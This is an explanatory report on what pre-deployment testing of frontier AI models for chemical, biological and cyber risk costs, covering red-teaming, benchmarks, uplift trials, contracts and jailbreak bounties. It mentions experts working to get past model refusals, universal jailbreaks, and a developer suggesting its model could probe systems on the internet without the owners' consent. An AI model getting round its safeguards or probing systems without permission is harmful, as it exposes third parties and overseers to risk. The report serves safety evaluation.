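# What expert red-teaming and human uplift studies cost in frontier AI testing

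## What human testing of a frontier model involves

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before a company releases one, it tests the finished or nearly finished model for safety, which is called pre-deployment testing. Software does much of this work, and people do the rest. In expert red-teaming, biologists, chemists and security specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. In human uplift studies, paid participants attempt a task with or without the model so that researchers can measure the difference.

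### Why developers test

Many people who might want to cause mass harm lack the skill to do it, and a model that answers technical questions at any hour could supply some of that skill. Developers therefore test most often for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks. In published safety frameworks, developers state which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Nearly all of these frameworks set thresholds in both areas, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

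Test results affect what companies release. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public document on the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged in September 2026 that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic therefore gives only vetted users Mythos 5.1 itself and gives everyone else a version with stricter safeguards.

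Testers want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with it than with other tools such as internet search. Much of the relevant knowledge was already in libraries and on the internet before these models existed, and a model that recites a textbook adds little danger if the textbook is easy to find online.

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless tasks as stand-ins. One is cell culture, in which a beginner thaws a vial of frozen human cells, feeds them, and moves them to fresh dishes as they multiply, without letting bacteria in. Laboratories do this every day for ordinary medical research, but it is also a step in producing many viruses, which grow only inside living cells. A developer that wants to know whether its new model helps a beginner culture cells has three main ways to find out.

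### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is the cheapest kind of test to repeat. It is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can score. For cell culture, a biologist might write a question about a flask that has turned cloudy overnight, with five possible explanations and one right answer. The developer asks the model several hundred such questions and counts the correct answers.

Zhang describes two biology benchmarks. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions from virologists with doctorates. Because the questions stay the same, a developer can compare this year's model with last year's, and another laboratory can check the score.

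A high test score shows that the model can correctly answer a well-put question, but not whether a beginner would think to ask it or could carry out the answer in a lab. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial on this so far. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares the problem to memorising a driver's manual, which does not prove that someone can drive.

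When models scored below specialists, developers could cite the gap to reassure people, but they largely no longer can. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Even automated tests require paying people to write the questions, specialists to sit the test and set a human score for comparison, and engineers to run it. Some tests also need material that no model could have seen in training. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to the company's own account, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes. After that, the main expense is the computing power needed to run the model during the test, which the developer buys from a provider or supplies from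 its own machines.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful its answers are. In a harmless version of the test, an experienced cell biologist would pose as a beginner, describe a cloudy culture flask badly, upload a blurred photograph, and keep pressing for detail. The biologist would notice problems that an answer key would miss, such as correct advice that leaves out a step novices often get wrong. In a real test, the subject is a weapon or a computer break-in, and the specialist also tries to talk the model out of refusing.

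Expert red-teaming is good at finding harmful behavior, because a single alarming conversation proves that the model can produce it, and the developer can respond at once. It shows much less about how far a model would help people in general. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the exercises stop once harmful content appears, so testers never learn whether a user could have used it, and that they seldom include a baseline of what the same user could do with a search engine. The results also depend on which experts take part. A virologist and a bioweapons historian will probe the model differently, and specialists disagree about how dangerous a given answer is.

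The main expense is specialists' time. Developers also need staff to write scenarios, prepare a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, and turn the conversations into findings that a release committee can use. They give some of this work to outside organisations, which may combine red-teaming with other tests. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio found that an early variant, running without the separate filtering software, rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

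### Human uplift studies

A human uplift study measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. The most rigorous kind is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Each group is called an arm. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance in confidence or hours of practice. Random assignment tends to even out such differences if the groups are large enough, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap in results to the AI.

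Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a wet lab, where people handle real cells, chemicals or other materials. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. To succeed at cell culture, a participant had to keep human kidney cells alive and multiplying through three transfers to fresh containers, with at least 85% of the cells alive at the last two transfers.

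In cell culture, one of the trial's five tasks, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet arm, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, which is about 1.25 here. If the AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap this large in its favour about 6% of the time, so the result falls just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. On the trial's main measure, which required success at cell culture and two harder tasks, the AI arm did no better, with 5.2% succeeding against 6.6% of the internet arm.

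Many uplift studies are planning studies, which involve no laboratory work. Participants write plans or answer questions, and specialists grade the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large planning study that Amazon ran on CBRN attack plans. One group planned with the model from the start, and another used only ordinary internet search. A third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with its help the next, which let the researchers separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A planning study costs less to run than a wet-lab trial, but it doesn't show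 whether someone who writes a good plan could carry it out.

Uplift studies also have weaknesses. The people developers worry about do not sign up for experiments, so students stand in for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for such tests, specifically warns that participants in the comparison group may use a commercial chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and phones they issued, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported occasional use. Participants may also use the AI poorly. In the same trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so a more practised group might have gained more. Finally, the result applies only to the models tested, and by METR's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

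A null result is especially easy to over-interpret, because it may mean either that the model gives no help or that the study had too few people to detect the help it gave. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. They also needed an independent statistician to make the random assignment, two coordinators to carry samples so that the assessors would not know whose they were, and trained safety officers to watch over people working alone with laboratory equipment. They also had to pay for cells, reagents and DNA sequencing. An external ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026)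 surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They found that the main barrier to research with human subjects in AI safety and ethics was a lack of time, funding and access to participants.

### Fixed and variable cost

A fixed cost stays the same however many people or models a tester covers. A variable cost rises with each one.

| Method | Who must be paid | Mostly fixed | Mostly variable |
|---|---|---|---|
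| Automated benchmark | Question writers, specialists who set the human score, engineers, compute provider | Writing and checking the questions | Compute for each model |
| Expert red-teaming | Red-teamers, scenario writers, staff who prepare the model and write up findings, compute provider | Scenarios, contracts, secure set-up | Specialists' days on each model |
| Planning study | Participants, recruiters, graders, statistician, ethics board, compute provider | Study design, ethics approval, scoring guide | Participants' and graders' hours |
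| Wet-lab trial | The same people as in a planning study, plus laboratory staff, safety officers and suppliers | Study design, pilot runs, approvals, laboratory set-up | Participants' hours, cells and reagents, sample testing |

Benchmarks show the effect of a high fixed cost most clearly. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, which is $290,000 per model if ten models are tested and $29,000 if a hundred are, before compute. The saving depends on the questions staying useful, and METR also observes that models surpass most benchmarks within months. Compute is the variable cost. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports $125,606 in charges for 3,069 attempts by nine models at a set of advanced mathematics problems, or about $41 an attempt. That was not a safety test, but compute costs in safety testing also grow with the number of attempts.

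The line between fixed and variable costs is less clear for trials. METR says that most of the costs are fixed, since adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This is true within a single trial. Hong and colleagues let their AI arm switch freely among models from three companies, and adding a fourth company's would have cost little more. But this design measures the models' combined effect, and comparing them would require a separate arm for each, with its own participants. A model released after the trial ends needs a new trial, so participants' wages are a variable cost for anyone planning a study of every release. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of 16 interviewees who run uplift studies explained that when reviewers ask about a different model, the team cannot just rerun the test because it would have to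 recruit a new group.

### Where the cost figures come from

Developers seldom publish their testing budgets. They describe the tests and the conclusions, but the descriptions can lack detail. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Estimating the cost of testing therefore means combining several kinds of evidence that measure different things.

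The most reliable cost figure is a total reported by the people who ran a study. The only such total for wet-lab trials is the $1.9 million that METR gives for the cell-culture trial and its companion tasks. Grant amounts are also reported, but a single grant may pay for part of a project or for several projects. Three funders supported the cell-culture trial, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tenders, in which a public agency invites bids for testing work, may state a maximum or expected price, and the winner may charge less. Bounties are rewards that developers offer to outsiders who find a way past a model's safeguards. They show what a success is worth to the company but are a poor guide to the price of an hour of expert time, because most people who try may earn nothing.

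The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the European rules then under negotiation would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. Testing would be part of that cost. The estimate relies on the organisation's assumptions about prices and predates most of the testing described above.

The remaining way to estimate the cost is to calculate it from a published study design. Hong and colleagues held 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person. With 153 participants and full attendance, that makes 23,868 hours, and multiplying by an hourly wage estimates their total pay. If the researchers don't disclose the wage, someone has to assume it, and the estimate is only as accurate as that assumption. It also leaves out everyone who was not a participant, including the team of four who, according to METR,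 focused on the trial for more than a year.

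## What do expert red-teamers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity charge?

An expert's bill is their hourly rate times the hours they work. Developers have published more about hours than rates, so this section covers hours first.

### How many hours experts spend

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. The experts learned to converse with the model, tried to get past its refusals, and judged whether it could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic did not publish their fees. Its rule of thumb for other fields is that subject specialists and people who know language models well need more than 100 hours between them to assess a model in one domain. Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could rerun on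 later models.

150 hours is about a month of full-time work for one person, so this was a small project by the standards of an engineering team. It was also a trial run, and the company said it ended with more experiments to do than at the start.

System cards from 2026 usually give the number of experts but not their hours. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's red-teaming panel at 12 or more experts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports ratings from three chemistry experts and a group of biology experts. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, puts the whole panel at possibly fewer than ten. Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but thought the judgement relied too heavily on so few people. The chemistry ratings,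 for example, are hard to interpret with only three raters, because two found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a score of zero.

The hours are public for one part of the Mythos 5.1 testing. Anthropic and an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. If all five biologists worked the full time, they spent 80 hours in total, not counting the time of the language-model specialists and the independent experts who graded the plans.

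Developers also have outside firms run whole sections of their testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety documents, lists the consultancy Deloitte as the expert red-teamer in Anthropic's biological testing. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on three sets of hacking challenges. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI with access from 2 to 9 April 2026. That autumn, it delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. These dates don't translate directly into expert hours because software did much of the work. SecureBio's virologists questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand in only one of the four parts of the assessment.

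### Daily and hourly rates

The most useful public benchmark for a daily rate comes from The Future Society's 2023 estimate of European compliance costs, which assumed that an outside evaluator charges $3,000 a day, or $375 an hour for an eight-hour day. The organisation had interviewed people at AI companies and evaluation groups, but it described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope. It also used the same rate for every field, so the figure can't be used to compare what virologists and cybersecurity experts charge.

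Salaries are easier to check. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* offers $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity, and asks for at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) fields. Over 2,080 paid hours a year, that is about $76 to $154 an hour before equity and benefits. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment estimated that Anthropic pays its research scientists in machine learning for biology the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. Those scientists do a different job, and could also work for drug companies or elsewhere in the AI industry.

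For cybersecurity, The Future Society found that Anthropic had advertised a salary of €424,906 for a research scientist on its cyber red team, the highest it came across in 2023. That is about €204 an hour, or $222 at the exchange rate it seems to have used. Chemistry expertise has no separate public price. OpenAI wants one person to cover both biological and chemical risks, and the British government bought both kinds of expertise in a single contract.

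An outside specialist has to charge more than an employee earns, because the fee must also cover unpaid gaps between contracts, insurance, administration and, at a firm, other people's salaries. The assumed $375 an hour is about 2.4 times the top of OpenAI's range for a biosafety specialist and 1.7 times the cybersecurity salary. That markup is plausible for a senior consultant, but the academics and independent researchers whom developers also hire may well accept less.

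### Fixed contracts

Governments publish what they pay, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has bought a lot of expert help. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles its contracts. British prices below exclude value-added tax.

AISI's main chemistry and biology contract went to Deloitte in February 2025 for £950,000, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Deloitte was to write questions and tasks, draw up scoring guides, have its experts take the tests to set a human score, grade answers, and support AISI's human uplift studies. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), the original call for bids, gave the same estimated value and a 12-month term, which works out to about £79,000 a month if the contract ran that long. At roughly $1.25 to the pound, £950,000 would buy nearly 400 expert days at The Future Society's rate. AISI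 must have received fewer, since the money also had to cover management and some laboratory studies, which Deloitte expected to subcontract for about 9% of the contract's value.

The news site PublicTechnology reported a contract of almost £460,000 with Pattern Labs, a security company, for work on the security of the models themselves over an initial six months from September 2024. That is about £77,000 a month for a research team that met an AISI researcher every week and regularly delivered reports, code and test data. The Deloitte contract had a similar monthly price but covered very different work.

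The contract closest to pure expert red-teaming is much smaller. In March 2024 DSIT agreed to buy *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* from Turing Innovations. The contract is now worth £160,750.23, or about 67 expert days at $3,000 each. The original price was lower, because DSIT published the notice only after a change to the contract had pushed the price over the disclosure threshold.

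The largest British contract also grew, from an initial estimate of £2.5 million to a total of £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The department awarded it to the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scoring bids 70% on quality and 20% on price. AISI (2025) also reported a contract worth £2.3 million to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025.

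The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, put €9.08 million into a tender for similar help, with six lots that include one for CBRN risks and one for cyber offence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. In the tender notice, the Commission asked contractors to run workshops on how harm might occur, set risk thresholds, and build evaluation tools that only the Commission would hold. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, according to SecureBio (2026), a member of the group. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, but the Commission could divide the money differently.

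None of these contracts shows a clear daily rate for specialists, because each also covers question writing, software and management. They are better evidence of what a government pays for a year of organised expert help, which ranges from the high hundreds of thousands to several million pounds, depending on how much research the contract includes.

### Payment for success

Bounties pay only for success. In biology, that usually means finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions.

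Bug bounty rewards for biology have risen. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000, and the company later raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which covered a system it had not yet released. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 to the first person who got answers to all ten of its questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top biology reward to $50,000 in July and made the programme permanent and private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

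OpenAI pays much more for ordinary security flaws than for some AI-specific safety problems. Its public programme for the latter, which covers problems such as an agent taking a harmful action at scale, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, and that bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. These rewards are for finding holes in OpenAI's own software, so they don't show what a hacker would charge to test whether a model can break into someone else's.

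Suppose, for illustration, that a virologist would need 100 hours to seriously attempt OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward and has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding. The expected payment is $2,500, or $25 an hour. At similar odds, a specialist who can charge $375 an hour has little financial reason to take part, though some will do it out of curiosity or concern, or for the reputation.

Offering a reward costs the developer little but provides less information than paying specialists by the hour. If nobody claims the reward, either the safeguards are strong or few capable people tried hard. Specialists on an hourly rate can report what they attempted and where they gave up, so the developer learns something even when they find nothing. But the developer pays for every hour, including fruitless ones, and cannot be sure of the final bill.

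A fixed contract makes the bill predictable and passes the risk of overruns to the contractor, who probably charges for taking it. The buyer also has to define the work in advance, which is hard when the model keeps changing. During the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, SecureBio received updated versions eleven days after it first got access. AISI's contract with Pattern Labs dealt with this difficulty by setting aside the first month to decide the precise requirements.

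Bounties also require paid staff. The specialist OpenAI advertised for would run the biology bounty day to day, revising its questions, reviewing applications, inviting known experts, and making the final judgement on each submission before OpenAI pays out.

### The price of one unpublished software flaw

Cybersecurity testing can involve buying zero-days, which are software flaws that nobody has published. Biology testing has no equivalent purchase. A realistic cybersecurity test measures whether a model can find and exploit a serious weakness in software that people use. Testers want unpublished flaws because the model's training data may have included descriptions of published ones.

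A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers and brokers sell them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

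At $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the work of building the tests. One flaw costs as much as 17 to 33 days of an expert's time at $3,000 a day. The flaws may not stay useful for long. Responsible practice usually requires testers to report a flaw to the software's maker, which then fixes it, and the details tend to become public. If a tester doesn't report a flaw, the software's users remain exposed.

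The figure comes from one executive who would be the buyer, and prices surely vary with the software. It is in the same general range as OpenAI's rewards for critical and exceptional flaws in its own products. Canal says one frontier developer dismissed the concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be testing systems whose owners have not agreed to it.

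Testers can get some realism for less than it costs to buy security flaws. Irregular built its 226 FrontierCyber challenges around real systems and grouped them by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Skilled engineers take a long time to write tasks like these, so the money goes to paying them instead of buying flaws.

### What raises the price

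Few people are qualified to red-team in biology, because they need to know how laboratory work fails, how weapons programmes have worked, and how to get the most out of a language model. People without that background cost less, but they miss things. Anthropic had some of its research fellows try the red-teaming task for Mythos 5.1, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward.

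The British contracts also suggest that the market has few suppliers. DSIT received three bids for the chemistry and biology work and 18 for the cyber and autonomy work, though the comparison is rough because the cyber contract was broader and worth five times as much. DSIT awarded its red-teaming contract to Turing Innovations without competition, on the ground that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work.

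Developers and governments also draw on the same organisations. Deloitte has worked for AISI and Anthropic. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI, built tests with Anthropic, and won contracts from the European Commission and the US government. Signature Science, a contractor, helped build some of Anthropic's virology tests. Its *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* offers red-teaming, question writing, scoring guides, uplift studies and laboratory checks, but lists no prices. When several developers prepare releases in the same month, they may all want the same virologists.

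Secrecy adds less visible costs. For its 2023 project, Anthropic built a secure interface that let experts use the model without the monitoring that applies to the public, and it concluded that such work needs trusted partners and strong information security. Someone has to check who the experts are before giving them access. The experts usually cannot publish their findings, which gives academics, whose careers depend on publications, a reason to ask for more money or decline. Secrecy also stops contractors from selling the same test twice. The European Commission will be the sole owner of the tools it ordered, so it has to cover the whole cost of making them.

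Time pressure probably also raises prices. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits, so a firm may pay a specialist to wait. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that evaluators have to "stay on their good side" because developers grant this access voluntarily, which makes it awkward to insist on more time.

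The Future Society assumed that each month of outside evaluation takes ten days of experts' time and 1.5 people on the developer's staff. It added a flat fee of €30,000 per evaluation, regardless of length, to cover the evaluator's support costs. At the salaries it assumed, a one-month evaluation costs about €92,000, including €27,600 (30%) for the experts' fees and €34,400 for the developer's staff. The flat fee is the weakest of these assumptions because it is based on the cost of certifying products such as cars and medical devices.

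### From hours to a total

The following bill is hypothetical. It covers 150 hours of testing in one field, the same number of hours as Anthropic's 2023 project, and an assumed 50 hours of preparation and report writing. Several experts work in parallel to finish within a month. The low rate is $150 an hour, the bottom of the reviewers' estimate for Anthropic's scientists and close to the top of OpenAI's advertised salary. The high rate is The Future Society's $375. Staff costs and the flat fee also come from The Future Society, converted into dollars. The low case leaves out the flat fee because the developer hires the experts directly.

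| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 150 hours of testing | $22,500 | $56,250 |
| 50 hours of preparation and report writing | $7,500 | $18,750 |
| 1.5 of the developer's staff for one month | $37,400 | $37,400 |
| Outside firm's flat fee | $0 | $32,600 |
| **Total** | **$67,400** | **$145,000** |

The high rate is 2.5 times the low one, but the high total is only a little over twice the low total, because the developer's staff cost the same in both cases. The totals work out to about $450 to $970 for each hour an expert spends with the model. The table does not include compute, the cost of building a secure interface, or the time of the senior people who read the report.

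The total also depends heavily on the number of hours, which is the least certain input. Doubling the experts' time to 400 hours and the staff's time to two months would raise the total to about $135,000 to $257,000. In cybersecurity, buying five unpublished flaws at Canal's prices would add $250,000 to $500,000, more than everything else in the example combined.

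## What do trials without a laboratory cost?

A planning study needs no cells, reagents or safety officers, so nearly all the money goes to people. There are fewer specialist graders than participants, but the graders charge several times as much per hour. In Amazon's large study, the graders probably cost more in total than the participants.

### How a planning study works

Researchers first decide which group the participants should represent. To measure how much a model helps non-experts, a study needs people who know a little about the subject, because people with no training may be unable to act on the model's advice and experts may not need it. Recruiters therefore set a minimum and a maximum level of education, survey applicants, and check their answers.

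Researchers then choose at random who gets the model. They may also balance the groups on a trait that could affect the results, such as experience with chatbots. Assignment costs almost nothing, but every extra group needs its own participants.

Participants usually work in sessions where supervisors keep the comparison group from using chatbots and stop sensitive material from leaving the room. Afterwards, staff remove clues from the participants' plans, such as a remark that a chatbot suggested a step, so that graders cannot tell who had access to the model.

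Finally, specialists score the plans. An open-ended plan has no answer key, so a specialist must read all of it. Because specialists disagree, researchers usually pay at least two to read each plan.

### Two studies from 2024

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the early controlled studies. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with only the internet and others also with one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

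Participants' time was the larger expense in this study. Each team had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, for a maximum of 3,600 hours across all teams. Eight specialists scored the plans, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements, which took 128 hours in total. If each specialist also spent an hour reading each of the 14 plans they discussed, that would add 112 hours, for a total of 240.

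RAND's participants were researchers, so their time was also expensive. At $76 an hour, the bottom of the salary range that OpenAI advertised for a biosafety specialist, 3,600 hours would cost about $274,000. The specialists' 240 hours would cost $90,000 at The Future Society's assumed rate of $375. RAND got only 15 plans to compare. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

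OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people worked alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and half were students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours to complete five tasks and typically needed about three hours. A virologist from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

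With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because a study that tests many outcomes is likely to find a few large differences by chance. OpenAI noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome tested. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a strict correction can hide real risks, and recommend publishing the results with and without it.

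OpenAI gave no total cost but wrote that such studies need a considerable budget for participants' pay, software and security, and that it had found few ways to save money. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents, ran criminal background checks, and trained everyone to handle sensitive information. The biologists worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a supervisor watched their screens. OpenAI stopped at 100 people partly because of the cost and partly because every repeat of the study exposes a new group of people to information about biological weapons.

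Both studies were too small to be very reassuring. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both may have overstated their results, in RAND's case because it tested only whether people could produce a plan.

### The Amazon study

Amazon's study was much larger and covered all four CBRN fields. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants needed at least one university-level course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear part required no coursework, because introductory nuclear physics teaches little that would help someone obtain nuclear material. Staff vetted every registrant by hand and tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with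 language models.

Two groups, one with Amazon's unreleased model and one with only internet search, attended for one day. A third group attended for two days and used the model to revise its plans. The first session lasted six hours and the second four. Each facilitator looked after 5 to 15 participants, fixed technical problems, and checked each plan at the end of the session for gaps and for wording that would reveal the use of the model. Staff checked the plans again before sending them to the graders.

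Amazon's graders were 46 technical experts and 32 operational experts. Most of the technical experts had, or were close to finishing, a doctorate in the relevant field. The operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime, or had long careers in the military, intelligence or police. The two groups add up to 78, but Gupta and colleagues put the total at 67 people, probably because the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people. Counting them once gives 67.

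At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan. The technical experts gave three scores to each stage of a plan and two to the plan as a whole. If two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, Amazon brought in another expert of the same kind. Each plan therefore got four to six gradings.

Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved at least one score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised existing plans. Only the radiological part met this standard, and Gupta and colleagues describe the result as slightly above the threshold.

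The comparison groups were expensive, but they changed the conclusion. Graders also judged whether the model's instructions were at least as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The graders said yes in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, and all four fields exceeded the 10% threshold that Amazon had set as a warning sign. Without the comparison to participants who had only a search engine, Amazon might have concluded that its model was dangerous in every field.

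Amazon then added training data aimed at the radiological weakness and updated the software that filters the model's answers. When it retested the model by the same method, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many people the retest involved. Repeating the whole radiological part would have required recruiting about 120 new participants and grading another 163 plans.

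### What the grading would cost

Gupta and colleagues publish the size of each group, which is enough to estimate the work, but not a budget, an hourly wage or the time each grading took.

The groups add up to 531 people, four more than the 527 that the authors report elsewhere. The 178 people who attended both days produced two plans each. The 178 who had only internet search and the 175 who used the model from the start produced one each, bringing the total to 709 plans. Each plan was graded four to six times, so the specialists completed between 2,836 and 4,254 gradings.

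The table below shows the cost for two assumed times per grading, at the low and high hourly rates from the previous section ($150 and $375).

| Hours per grading | Hourly rate | 2,836 gradings | 4,254 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $425,400 | $638,100 |
| 1 | $375 | $1,063,500 | $1,595,250 |
| 2 | $150 | $850,800 | $1,276,200 |
| 2 | $375 | $2,127,000 | $3,190,500 |

One hour is a reasonable assumption for grading a plan that someone wrote in a six-hour session. The plans were probably not long, because Amazon told its graders to accept bullet points if the important steps were there. But a technical expert grading a five-stage plan had to give 17 scores and judge each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. At one hour per plan, the 67 graders would have worked an average of 42 to 63 hours each.

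The grading workload was uneven. With two technical gradings per plan, the chemical and biological experts each had about 30 plans to read. If the same 11 people covered both the radiological and nuclear fields, they each had about 62. Amazon could add participants by sending more invitations, but finding another radiological weapons expert is harder, so a shortage of these experts could delay the whole study.

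On the first day, 531 participants worked for six hours each, and on the second, 178 worked for four hours each, for a total of 3,898 hours. That is about five and a half hours of writing per plan, compared with four to six hours of grading, so the difference in cost comes from the hourly rates.

Participant pay can be estimated from the Scale AI and SecureBio study described below, which paid $28 or $50 an hour depending on the task. Facilitators would have worked 260 to 780 hours, depending on how many participants each one looked after. Vetting 2,000 registrants at an assumed 15 minutes each would take another 500 hours. The cost estimate below assumes $50 an hour for facilitators and vetting staff, and one hour per grading.

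| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | $109,000 | $195,000 |
| Specialists' grading | $425,000 | $1,595,000 |
| Facilitators | $13,000 | $39,000 |
| Vetting of registrants | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$572,000** | **$1,854,000** |

Grading makes up 74% of the low total and 86% of the high one. Both totals exclude the cost of designing the scenarios, building the software, securing and running the model, and analysing the results, so the real cost was probably higher unless the graders worked quickly or accepted lower pay.

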